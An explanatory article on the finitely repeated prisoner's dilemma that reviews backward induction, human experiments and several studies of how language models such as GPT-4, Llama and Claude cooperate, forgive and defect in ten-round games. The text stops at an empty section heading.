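# How language-model agents cooperate and defect in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and what one selfish agent does to a group

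## The finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma and how people play it

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. A player always scores higher by defecting, yet both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. In the finitely repeated version, the same two players play a fixed number of rounds, which both know in advance. Each can respond to what the other did in the previous round, but both know that no response can follow the last round. Economists use the game as a simple model of overfishing, competition between two firms, and teamwork where nobody can see who worked hard. More recently, researchers have given it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because companies have begun to deploy them as agents that negotiate and buy things for people.

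### One round, then ten

The standard payoffs come from the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) uses them in its experiments. Each cell lists the player's own points first and the opponent's second.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
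| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round against a cooperator, a player gets 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating. Against a defector, the player gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defection scores higher whatever the opponent does, so game theorists call it the dominant choice. But two players who both defect for this reason get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Over repeated rounds, steady cooperation also beats taking turns exploiting each other, since alternating between 5 and 0 averages only 2.5 points a round.

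Repeating the game lets a player punish a defection by defecting in the next round, but this threat fails when both players know which round is last. The argument is called backward induction. In round ten, the last, no later round remains for punishment, so both players defect as they would in a single game. Both can foresee this in round nine, and nothing they do then can change it, so they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. Two players who reason this way earn 10 points each, whereas steady cooperation would have earned them 30 each.

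This argument needs much stronger assumptions for early rounds than for late ones. Defecting in round ten requires only that a player want more points, because, as Pal and colleagues stress, it is the best move whatever the player believes about the opponent. Defecting in round nine also requires the player to be confident that the opponent will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine. For round eight, the player must be confident that the opponent is confident of this, and by round one the chain of beliefs about beliefs is nine links long. So a player who cooperates through round nine and then defects may be reasoning correctly. Cooperating in round ten gives up 1 or 2 points for certain, so a player who does it has either made a mistake or cares about something besides points.

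Backward induction also assumes an opponent who reasons the same way, and not every opponent does. Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, right up to the end, whether or not copying pays. Against it the totals over ten rounds look like this:

| Player's plan | Player's points | Tit-for-tat's points |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in all ten rounds | 10 × 3 = 30 | 30 |
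| Defect only in round ten | 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 | 27 |
| Defect in rounds nine and ten | 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30 | 25 |
| Defect only in round five | 8 × 3 + 5 + 0 = 29 | 29 |
| Defect in all ten rounds | 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 | 9 |

The best plan against tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last. Starting to defect one round earlier lowers the player's total by 2 points, because it replaces a round of mutual cooperation with one of mutual defection. A player who starts in round *m* and never stops earns 2*m* + 12. In the bottom row, an always-defect player beats tit-for-tat by 14 to 9 but earns less than half of what a cooperator earns, so trying to outscore the opponent is a poor way to earn points in this game.

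### When the opponent might be a cooperator

A player rarely knows for sure that the opponent plays tit-for-tat. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) offers a simple way to calculate how likely a cooperative opponent must be for cooperation to be worthwhile. It allows only two kinds of player: one who always defects, and one who plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until the opponent defects once and then defecting for the rest of the game. Over ten rounds against a grim-trigger opponent, grim trigger earns 30 points and always defecting earns 14. Against an opponent who always defects, grim trigger earns 9 and always defecting earns 10. Playing grim trigger therefore gains 16 points against the first kind of opponent and loses 1 against the second, so it has the higher expected score when the chance of meeting a grim-trigger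 opponent exceeds 1 in 17, or about 6 per cent.

In general the required probability is

ℓ / ((*H* − 1) + ℓ − *g*),

where *H* is the number of rounds, *g* is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and ℓ is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. Both are in units of the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which is 2 points here, so *g* = 1 and ℓ = 0.5. With four rounds the threshold rises to 20 per cent. With two rounds it reaches 100 per cent. Length matters because the possible gain grows with every extra round while the risk stays at a single bad round, after which a conditional cooperator stops cooperating. (The sum even understates the case for starting cooperatively, as Embrey and colleagues point out, since a player could do better than grim trigger by defecting in the last round.)

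This explains why someone might cooperate with a possible cooperator, but not why two self-interested players, neither committed to any strategy, would cooperate with each other. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) gave the classic answer in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Suppose one player, Row, is self-interested, but the other, Column, thinks there is a small chance that Row can only play tit-for-tat.

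Suppose Row defects while Column cooperates. A tit-for-tat player would never do that, so Column now knows that Row isn't one and, by backward induction, both defect in every remaining round. If many rounds remain, Row has given up a long stretch of cooperation for one good round. Row therefore does better to act exactly like a tit-for-tat player and keep Column unsure. Column can work this out, and concludes that it does better by cooperating whichever kind of player Row is. Defecting becomes worthwhile only near the end, when there is little future cooperation left to lose. The economists proved that there is an upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects, and that this limit depends on the payoffs and the size of Column's doubt but not on the length of the game.

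The bound is high, though. With the payoffs above and a 10 per cent chance that Row is a tit-for-tat player, the proof guarantees Row's good behaviour only while more than 62 rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues say their bounds are loose, and give an example in which the bound is ten rounds but one should expect defection only in the last. For a ten-round game, then, the theorem shows why cooperation could be rational but does not guarantee it.

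The same paper extends the argument in two ways that matter for applying it. First, Column may know that Row is self-interested while Row is unsure whether Column knows. Row then still has reason to pretend otherwise, and Column has reason to go along with the pretense. Second, the kind of doubt matters more than whether anyone really holds it. If each player suspects only that the other enjoys mutual cooperation, they may cooperate until near the end, but they may also defect throughout. If only one player has this suspicion, both defect from the start.

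### Strategies, and two rates that describe them

Win-stay-lose-shift, like tit-for-tat and grim trigger, comes up often in this literature. It starts by cooperating, repeats its last move if that earned 3 or 5 points, and changes it if it earned 0 or 1. All three strategies cooperate as long as the opponent does, so they behave differently only after someone defects. In the invented eight-round sequence below, C stands for cooperation and D for defection, and the opponent defects in rounds three and five.

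| | Moves in rounds 1–8 | Reciprocation rate | Forgiveness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C C D C D C C C | | |
| Tit-for-tat | C C C D C D C C | 5 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Grim trigger | C C C D D D D D | 2 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C C C D D C C C | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

The two rates on the right are the ones Affonso (2026) computed for language models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. The reciprocation rate is how often a player cooperates in the round after the opponent cooperated, and the forgiveness rate is how often the player cooperates in the round after the opponent defected. Here the opponent cooperated in rounds one, two, four, six and seven, so the reciprocation rate depends on the player's moves in rounds two, three, five, seven and eight, and the forgiveness rate depends on the player's moves in rounds four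 and six. A player that always defects scores zero on both.

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both have a forgiveness rate of zero, but tit-for-tat resumes cooperating as soon as the opponent does, while grim trigger never cooperates again. They differ in their reciprocation rate after a first defection, so a forgiveness rate near zero doesn't prove that a player holds a grudge. Endgame defection, the switch from cooperation to defection in the last round or rounds, also lowers the reciprocation rate. A player who cooperates nine times with a steady cooperator and defects in round ten has a reciprocation rate of 8 in 9, or 89 per cent. A reader who saw only that figure might mistake the endgame defection for occasional carelessness.

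Pal and colleagues split the rates further, describing a strategy by five probabilities of cooperating: in the first round, after mutual cooperation, after cooperating with a defector, after defecting on a cooperator, and after mutual defection. Tit-for-tat is (1; 1, 0, 1, 0), grim trigger is (1; 1, 0, 0, 0), and win-stay-lose-shift is (1; 1, 0, 0, 1). The notation can also describe milder versions, such as generous tit-for-tat, which replaces both zeros of tit-for-tat with a small probability of cooperating.

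### What people do

Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran the first experiment in 1950, having two economists play the game repeatedly. Dresher and Flood found cooperation, and so did later experimenters. Researchers have had more difficulty determining how play changes as people gain experience. If players slowly discover backward induction, cooperation should disappear.

For a 1986 paper on what they called end behaviour, Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had people play 25 ten-round games, changing partners after each. In Embrey and colleagues' summary, the share of games in which both players cooperated until one defected, and both defected from then on, rose from 17.8 per cent in the first five games to 95.6 per cent in the last five. Players also intended to defect earlier, with the average intended round of first defection falling from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the twenty-fifth.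 That looks like backward induction, one round at a time. The averages for intended defection are less reliable than the shares, however, because Selten and Stoecker partly inferred intentions from written comments, and the group of players included in the averages changed from game to game.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller, 1993), by contrast, found that people first defected later, on average, as they gained experience. Fourteen people played 20 ten-round games, and the average first defection moved from round 1.5 in the first game to round 5.5 in the last. Cooperation in round one rose from 36 to 86 per cent, while cooperation in round ten fell from 14 per cent to zero.

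Embrey and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from five experiments, including this one, with 340 participants in all, and added a new experiment in which most participants played 30 games. They argue that people learn two things at once. At first, many defect early and then try to restore cooperation. With practice they settle on a threshold strategy, which means cooperating as long as the opponent does, up to some planned round, then defecting for good. In the five older experiments, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 52 per cent in the first game to 79 per cent in the last. As early defections become rarer, the average first defection comes later. But people also learn to plan their defection for an earlier round, because the best reply to somebody who will defect in round eight is to defect in round seven. Among pairs who got past the first round in the most cooperative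 version of the new experiment, the round in which cooperation usually ended moved about one round earlier for every ten games played.

That version lasted eight rounds. The temptation to defect, relative to the gains from cooperation, was the same as in the 3, 5, 0, 1 matrix, but players lost more by cooperating with a defector. People cooperated in the first round 80 per cent of the time in their first fifteen games and 88 per cent in their next fifteen. Last-round cooperation fell from 9 to 3 per cent over the same games. With four rounds and a stronger temptation, first-round cooperation started at 29 per cent and fell to about 20.

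The value of cooperating explains most of why longer games bring more cooperation, though the common explanation, that people cannot reason backward through many rounds, may also be partly right. The new experiment tested this by comparing a four-round game with mild payoffs to an eight-round game with harsh ones. Both have the same threshold in the formula above, about 41 per cent, but the eight-round game takes twice as many steps of backward reasoning, so it should have brought more cooperation if limited reasoning were the cause. First-round cooperation stayed mostly between 40 and 60 per cent in both, with no statistically significant difference. In the later games people played, it was 57 per cent with eight rounds and 45 per cent with four, and with three sessions of each, limited reasoning may still have some effect.

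Nobody has observed cooperation unravel completely in a game that initially favoured it. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated a thousand games. In the mild eight-round version, simulated first-round cooperation was falling slowly but was still above 80 per cent after long experience.

Experiments have given mixed support to the argument that doubt about the opponent sustains cooperation. Andreoni and Miller tested it by sometimes replacing the human partner with a computer that played tit-for-tat. People cooperated most when the chance of meeting the computer was one half, and least when they played single rounds with strangers. Andreoni and Miller judged the reputation model a good predictor. Cox and colleagues (2015) used a variant in which the players moved one after the other, and showed the first mover how the second had behaved in earlier games.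 Cooperation rose, although this information should have removed the doubt and, with it, the cooperation.

Some people also cooperate when no future rounds can reward them for it. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured this in a public goods game, a group version of the dilemma. Each of four players received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so contributing a token created 1.6 tokens for the group and cost the contributor 0.6. They played the game only once. The experimenters asked each of 44 students how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others, and the answers affected how much real money the students earned.

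Half of the students, 22 of them, were conditional cooperators who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen, about 30 per cent, gave nothing regardless of what the others did. Another six matched the others up to about half of the endowment, then gave less as the others gave more, and three fitted no pattern. Even the conditional cooperators favoured themselves. They offered more than the others' average in only 11.9 per cent of their answers, and only four students matched it exactly. Fischbacher and colleagues tentatively concluded that if people respond to the average and aim slightly below it, and a third of the group gives nothing, contributions should gradually fall in repeated play, even though most of the group would have been willing to cooperate. A common pot makes this worse than a two-player game would, because a contributor who gives less to punish the free rider also punishes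 everybody else.

### How a language model plays

Language models take in and produce text, so an experimenter has to present the game in writing. Following earlier work, Affonso built the prompt, the text given to the model, from three parts: the rules, including the payoffs in words and the total number of rounds; a history of every move so far; and a question asking for the next choice. A program extracts the model's choice from its reply, does the same for the opponent, calculates the points, adds the round to the history and sends the whole prompt again. The opponent may be another model or a short program that plays tit-for-tat.

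Small choices of wording could distort the results, so experimenters take precautions. Pal and colleagues called the two options L and R instead of "cooperate" and "defect", which a model might recognise from textbooks. They also asked for a single letter with no explanation. Affonso drew the letters at random from six neutral pairs and shuffled the order of the options, in case a model favoured a particular letter or whichever option came first. Affonso also kept the models' written reasons. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) put the rules in an instruction that stayed the same for the whole game and sent the history separately each round.

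Researchers can also study a model's strategy without having it play a game. In their main experiment, Pal and colleagues described one possible outcome of the previous round, asked the model for its next move, and repeated the question 50 times for each outcome. This method measures the five probabilities directly, including those for situations that a friendly game would never reach. It cannot show how a model reacts to a long history or to the approach of a last round, so they also ran complete ten-round games.

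A language model carries nothing over from one game to the next unless the experimenter writes it into the prompt. The programming interface that researchers usually use keeps no record of earlier prompts, and playing does not change the model. In the two-player games of Jung and colleagues, for instance, every new game began with an empty history. Most of these experiments therefore have no counterpart to the slow learning that people show over 20 or 30 games with changing partners. However, a model is not a beginner in the ordinary sense, because its training text included a good deal of published game theory.

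This makes it hard to choose a human baseline for the models. Affonso compares models with people who cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the final round. In the older experiments that Embrey and colleagues reanalysed, final-round cooperation ranged from 10 to 37 per cent in people's first game and from 0 to 27 per cent in their last, depending on the payoffs and the number of rounds. A model that cooperates in a quarter of final rounds would be similar to some of the newcomers but unusually cooperative compared with most of the experienced players.

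## GPT-4 after a single defection

Many later experiments follow the design of *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). A 2023 preprint with the same title covered OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The published version covers GPT-4, the older OpenAI models text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, Anthropic's Claude 2, and Meta's Llama 2. The paper's best-known result is that GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game after its opponent defected once, even though the opponent cooperated in every later round.

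### Ten rounds against an opponent that defects once

Akata and colleagues used these payoffs, again with the player's own points first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Player defects** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

A player who cooperates with a defector scores 5 points less than if they had also defected, while mutual cooperation earns each player only 3 points a round more than mutual defection. By Embrey and colleagues' formula, cooperating over ten rounds of this game is worthwhile only if the chance of facing a grim-trigger opponent exceeds 1 in 6, compared with 1 in 17 for the matrix with payoffs 3, 5, 0 and 1.

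In the prompt, the researchers called the options F and J and told the model that it would play ten rounds with the same player. The model answered with a single letter. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero, so repeating a game would produce much the same moves. The evidence therefore comes from varying the prompt and the opponent rather than from running many trials.

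Each model played every other model, a copy of itself, and three simple programs. One program always cooperated and one always defected. The third defected in round one and cooperated in the other nine. The researchers included it to see whether a model would start cooperating again after the first-round defection.

Against this third program, GPT-4 cooperated in round one and got nothing, while the program defected and got 10 points. The program then cooperated in every remaining round, and GPT-4 defected in all nine. Tit-for-tat would also have defected in round two, but it would have gone back to cooperating in round three. GPT-4 finished with 90 points and the program with 10.

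The opponent defected only once, so GPT-4's forgiveness rate in this game depends on a single decision, in round two. The reciprocation rate shows GPT-4's refusal to make peace, because GPT-4 defected after each of the eight times the opponent cooperated in rounds two to nine.

Akata and colleagues tested whether the wording was responsible by changing the order of the options and the letters labelling them, and by replacing points with dollars or coins. They also tried two cover stories, stated a goal for the player, lengthened the game, and wrote the numbers out as text. GPT-4 still tended not to cooperate again after a defection. Across the combinations of letters and units, both players cooperated in at most a tenth of the rounds, except in two combinations that used coins. The researchers conclude that no particular feature of the prompt explains the behaviour. The coin results count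 a little against this, since the game has the same structure whether it is played for coins or points.

### GPT-4 with its other opponents

Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as "particularly unforgiving and selfish" in these games and attribute its good scores to its readiness to defect. The word "selfish" doesn't fit the rest of their results very well.

| Opponent | Rounds in which GPT-4 defected | GPT-4's points |
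|---|---|---|
| Program that always cooperates | 0 | 80 |
| Llama 2 | 0 | 80 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0 | 80 |
| Copy of GPT-4 | 0 | 80 |
| Claude 2 | 7 | 43 |
| text-davinci-003 | 8 | 83 |
| Program that defects once | 9 | 90 |
| Program that always defects | 9 | 45 |

GPT-4 cooperated to the end with every opponent that did the same. The first three opponents in the table cooperated with everyone, so GPT-4 could have scored 100 points against each by defecting throughout. Over all eight opponents, the always-defect program earned 640 points and GPT-4 earned 581. Claude 2, which cooperated in only one or two rounds of each game, earned 631. GPT-4 beat the average of the other players, but a more selfish player would have scored higher because so many opponents cooperated unconditionally.

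The games of text-davinci-003 show why a model shouldn't be judged by its play against one opponent. It defected only once against the program that defects once, so it was more forgiving than GPT-4 on that test. But it defected in nine rounds out of ten against the program that always cooperates.

### Telling GPT-4 that players make mistakes

Akata and colleagues then looked for a prompt that would get GPT-4 to cooperate again. They took the idea from an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in which people forgave defections more readily if they knew that other players sometimes made mistakes. When they told GPT-4 that the other player could make mistakes, it started cooperating again, from round three according to the preprint.

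In a separate test, the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, and GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. The table compares the three prompts and includes unconditional cooperation for reference. The points for the prompt about mistakes assume that once GPT-4 resumed cooperating, it continued to the end.

| | Moves in rounds 1–10 | GPT-4's points | Opponent's points |
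|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | D C C C C C C C C C | | |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | C D D D D D D D D D | 90 | 10 |
| GPT-4, prompt about mistakes | C D C C C C C C C C | 74 | 74 |
| GPT-4, advance warning | D D D D D D D D D D | 95 | 5 |
| Cooperation throughout | C C C C C C C C C C | 72 | 82 |

When given the remark about mistakes, GPT-4 still punished the defection in round two but then cooperated, as tit-for-tat does. Its reciprocation rate rose from 0 in 8 to 8 in 8. As a result, GPT-4 scored 16 fewer points and its opponent scored 64 more.

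The change has two possible explanations. If the first defection might have been an accident, it is weaker evidence of what the opponent will do next, so GPT-4 had a reason to try cooperating again. Or GPT-4 may have taken the remark as a hint that the experimenter wanted forgiveness. Varying the stated frequency of mistakes would help to decide between these explanations, because a player who weighs the evidence should forgive less readily when mistakes are rare.

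The published version adds an experiment with 195 people, who each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten rounds of a coordination game. The researchers told participants that their opponent might be a person or an artificial agent, but everyone played GPT-4. One group faced GPT-4 with the basic prompt, and the other faced a version that had to predict the person's next move before choosing its own, a method the researchers call social chain-of-thought.

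In the prisoner's dilemma, the prediction step made mutual cooperation slightly more common (p = 0.01) but had no detectable effect on people's scores (p = 0.64). Across both games, participants more often believed that the version with the prediction step was human. The researchers did not use the remark about mistakes in this experiment, so it is unknown whether it would help GPT-4 and a person recover from a defection. No participants played each other, so the experiment provides no human baseline for judging how forgiving GPT-4 was.

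### Calculation or a fixed rule

From round two onward, defection gave GPT-4 the highest score against this opponent, so being unforgiving was not necessarily a fault. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that continual defection is also the equilibrium when the number of rounds is known, meaning that neither player could gain by changing plans alone. GPT-4 may therefore have calculated that defection would score best, or it may have followed a fixed rule such as grim trigger. Both would produce the same nine defections, so telling them apart requires testing GPT-4 with other prompts and opponents.

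Defecting in the last round always earns more points than cooperating, so a player that had worked out the equilibrium would have defected at least then. GPT-4 cooperated in round ten with the always-cooperating program, Llama 2, text-davinci-002 and its own copy, giving up 2 points each time.

A second test changes how the game ends. If the game has only a small chance of stopping after each round, players can usually punish a defector in a later round, so cooperation should be easier to sustain than with a known end. Pal and colleagues, who describe GPT-4's play as similar to grim trigger, report from the supplement to Akata and colleagues' paper that GPT-4 defected in every round when the prompt mentioned even a very small chance of stopping. Yet GPT-4 had cooperated when the end was known, where the theoretical case for defection is stronger. Pal and colleagues could not reproduce this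 result with GPT-4o or the other later models they tested, which continued to cooperate.

People cooperate more when they do not know which round will be the last, as theory predicts. In the experiment that Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) used as the human baseline for *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, people cooperated 21 per cent of the time when they knew that the game would last four rounds. They cooperated 38 per cent of the time when each round had a 75 per cent chance of leading to another, which also gives four rounds on average. Zheng and colleagues repeated the design with six models newer than GPT-4. Those models also cooperated more when further rounds were possible, but they adjusted less to changes in the game than people did.

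Pal and colleagues changed even less of the prompt, telling five later models that the game would last either at least ten rounds or exactly ten. All five cooperated throughout in the first version. In the second, GPT-5 defected in round ten of every game and the other four never defected. A fixed rule based only on past moves would produce the same play in both versions, so GPT-5 was the only one of the five to show that it took the known end into account.

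The strongest evidence that GPT-4 calculates is the test with the advance warning. GPT-4 was told that the opponent would cooperate from round two whatever happened, and it chose the moves that earned the most points. But a rule of responding to defection could have produced the same moves if the mention of a future defection was enough to trigger it. A prompt that promised cooperation in all ten rounds would distinguish the two explanations, because a calculating player would still defect and a grim-trigger player would not.

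Together, these tests suggest that GPT-4 follows a rule close to grim trigger, though imperfectly. In the game against Claude 2 in the table above, GPT-4 defected seven times and scored 43 points. That total is possible only with seven rounds of mutual defection, one of mutual cooperation, and two in which GPT-4 cooperated while Claude 2 defected. Under grim trigger, GPT-4 would have cooperated against a defection only once.

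Akata and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may be unable to use backward induction or plan long-term because it was trained to predict the next piece of text. Their results do suggest that GPT-4 wasn't reasoning backward in these games. But they are weaker evidence that it couldn't, since a model that must reply with one letter can't work through ten rounds in writing.

The choice of opponent also limits what the main test can show about forgiveness. The program that defects once never retaliates, so GPT-4 lost nothing by refusing to cooperate with it. Suspicious tit-for-tat, which is tit-for-tat with a defection in round one, would be a better opponent because refusing to forgive it would lose points. GPT-4's sequence of one cooperation and nine defections would earn 50 points against it, while cooperating in every round would earn 72.

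### Models that forgave more than people

*Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) seems to contradict the GPT-4 result. It tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, and found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people and especially forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30 per cent of the time.

The opponent was a program that cooperated in each round with a fixed probability, which Fontana and colleagues varied from 0 to 1. They ran 100 games at each setting, with the standard payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the prompt stated this number. They also quizzed the models on the rules, past moves and the current score to check that they could follow the game. The models answered most types of question correctly 80 to 100 per cent of the time.

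Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated at most 40 per cent of the time. Above that level, its cooperation rose steeply, and fastest between 60 and 70 per cent. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. It cooperated in 20 to 40 per cent of rounds with mostly hostile opponents and never reached full cooperation, even with an opponent that always cooperated. Llama 3 nearly always cooperated with an opponent that never defected, but less than 30 per cent of the time with any other.

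Fontana and colleagues also estimated which familiar strategy best matched each model's moves. Llama 3 best matched grim trigger, however hostile its opponent was. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 best matched grim trigger against hostile opponents, and unconditional cooperation against opponents that cooperated more than about 60 per cent of the time. So Llama 3 behaved much as GPT-4 had, and the two studies' results differ only for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 against fairly friendly opponents.

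The difference in opponents could explain part of that disagreement. Against a random player, a single defection is one move among many, and a model can respond to the overall frequency of defection. In the GPT-4 test, the opponent defected in the first round, so its defection rate was 100 per cent after round one and still above 30 per cent after round three. A player using Llama 2's threshold might not have cooperated at first but should have been cooperating by round five. GPT-4 never did, so the timing of the defection can't be the whole explanation.

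The game's length and payoffs also made cooperation easier to justify in the later study. By the formula above, cooperating in a 100-round game with the standard payoffs is worthwhile if the chance of facing a grim-trigger opponent is at least 1 in 197, compared with 1 in 6 in the games of Akata and colleagues. It is uncertain whether the models took this into account.

The prompts also differed. Both studies tested the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, so its results give some idea of how much the whole design matters. In Akata and colleagues' ten-round games, it cooperated in every round, even with the program that always defected. In Fontana and colleagues' 100-round games, it began defecting steadily against such a program after about five to ten rounds, as long as the prompt showed only the last ten rounds. Fontana and colleagues called the options "Cooperate" and "Defect",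 told the model to aim for the most points in the long run, included running totals, asked for a reason after each choice, and used a temperature of 0.7. Any of these could have made the difference. Llama 2 also chose the same option in every round of Akata and colleagues' coordination game, so its constant cooperation in their prisoner's dilemma may have come from a tendency to repeat one answer.

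The comparison with people is the weakest part of the later study. Fontana and colleagues tested no human participants and relied on published experiments in which the length of the game was uncertain, whereas their models were told that there would be 100 rounds. Forgiveness also can't help against a random opponent, because that opponent ignores the other player's moves. Against an opponent that cooperates 80 per cent of the time, cooperating earns an average of 2.4 points a round and defecting earns 4.2. Llama 2 may have been friendly in that setting out of goodwill, or because it failed to detect that its own moves had no effect.

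The models in these two studies, all since replaced by newer ones, differ widely in how they respond to a defection, even within one family. Llama 3 was the least forgiving of the three models that Fontana and colleagues tested, but Llama 3.3 was the only one of the five in Pal and colleagues' main experiment that sometimes cooperated right after the other player had exploited it.

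## Twenty-five models in ten-round games

The studies of GPT-4 and Llama used different prompts, payoffs and opponents, so the models they tested are hard to compare. Affonso gave 25 models from seven developers the same 38 games in the same words. Ten were cooperation games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, and three related games about sharing a resource, splitting a restaurant bill and avoiding a crowded bar. Cooperation in these ten games ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in auctions and coordination games.

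### Thirteen programs as opponents

The prompt used random letters for the options. One version of the prisoner's dilemma used the standard payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1, and the others made defection more or less tempting. Affonso lists the contents of the rules as the mechanics, the payoffs, the number of rounds and the player's role. The list includes no instruction to earn as many points as possible, so a model that gave up points was not disobeying the prompt.

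In the prisoner's dilemma, the models faced 13 simple programs. Three ignore what the other player does; one always cooperates, one always defects and one chooses at random. Seven reward cooperation: tit-for-tat, a near-duplicate called mirror, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift, generous tit-for-tat (which forgives a defection 10 per cent of the time), a program that punishes with longer and longer runs of defection, and one that cooperates if the opponent has cooperated more than half the time. The other three are hard to cooperate with. They are suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection, and two programs that do the opposite of whatever the opponent did last.

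Sixteen models, most of them small and cheap, also played each other and copies of themselves, with five games for each combination. The nine frontier models, the developers' larger and more expensive ones, played only against programs, with one game for each combination. Claude Opus 4.6 is a frontier model, so it never played another language model in this study. Its cooperation figures come from 72 games, compared with 378 for GPT-5 Nano.

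The table gives results for 13 of the 25 models, as percentages. The last column, calculated from Affonso's counts, shows how often each model's opponents cooperated in rounds one to nine.

| Model | Met | Overall cooperation | Reciprocation rate | Forgiveness rate | Opponents' cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programs | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Programs | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 71 |
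| Gemini 3 Flash | Models and programs | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 | 62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Programs | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1 | Programs | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 68 |
| GPT-4o Mini | Models and programs | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | Programs | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 | 66 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Models and programs | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 | 50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Models and programs | 36.6 | 50.7 | 22.8 | 53 |
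| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programs | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 52 |
| GPT-5.3 | Programs | 23.0 | 34.0 | 1.8 | 53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Models and programs | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 | 37 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Models and programs | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 31 |

Overall cooperation is a poor way to compare models that faced different opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, cooperated about 30 percentage points less than the large Claude models, which Affonso reads as a sign that Anthropic's training makes more capable models more cooperative. But Haiku's opponents cooperated half the time, while Opus 4.6's did so nearly three-quarters of the time. If Haiku had kept its reciprocation and forgiveness rates but faced opponents as cooperative as Opus's, its cooperation after round one would have risen from 37 to 51 per cent, closing nearly half the gap. Haiku's behaviour caused part of the difference in opponents,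 since a player who cooperates less gets less cooperation back. The reciprocation and forgiveness rates are better for comparing models, although they too pool all ten cooperation games.

### Changes from one generation to the next

Cooperation fell with each generation of OpenAI's small models. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5 per cent and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 per cent. The cooperation rate of the still smaller Nano models fell from 15.1 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5. Cooperation rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. These models all played under the same design, so the trends are more reliable than the comparison between Haiku and Opus.

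Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, cooperation fell by a factor of eight, and defection rose from 50 to 94 per cent of rounds, which is less than double. Affonso overstates this change, writing that a company that replaced the first model with the second would get one that "defects 33 times more frequently". The factor of 33 is the fall in cooperation between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

The larger models show no steady trend across versions. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.3 only 23.0 per cent, and GPT-5.4 48.4 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7 per cent. These differences between neighbouring versions are larger than the margins of error, so a model released after the study appeared in April 2026 may not play like its predecessor. Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size, generation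 or reasoning ability. The four large Claude models fit this conclusion, since they were within 2.5 points of each other, but OpenAI's and Google's models fit it badly, because each company had models that almost never cooperated and models that cooperated more than half the time.

Extra reasoning made little difference to how much models cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without its thinking mode and 39.3 per cent with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 28.5 and 26.5 per cent. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated somewhat more than its ordinary model, V3 (36.6 per cent against 31.0). R1 was also much more forgiving, cooperating after 22.8 per cent of defections, compared with 8.8 per cent for V3.

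### Who reciprocates and who forgives

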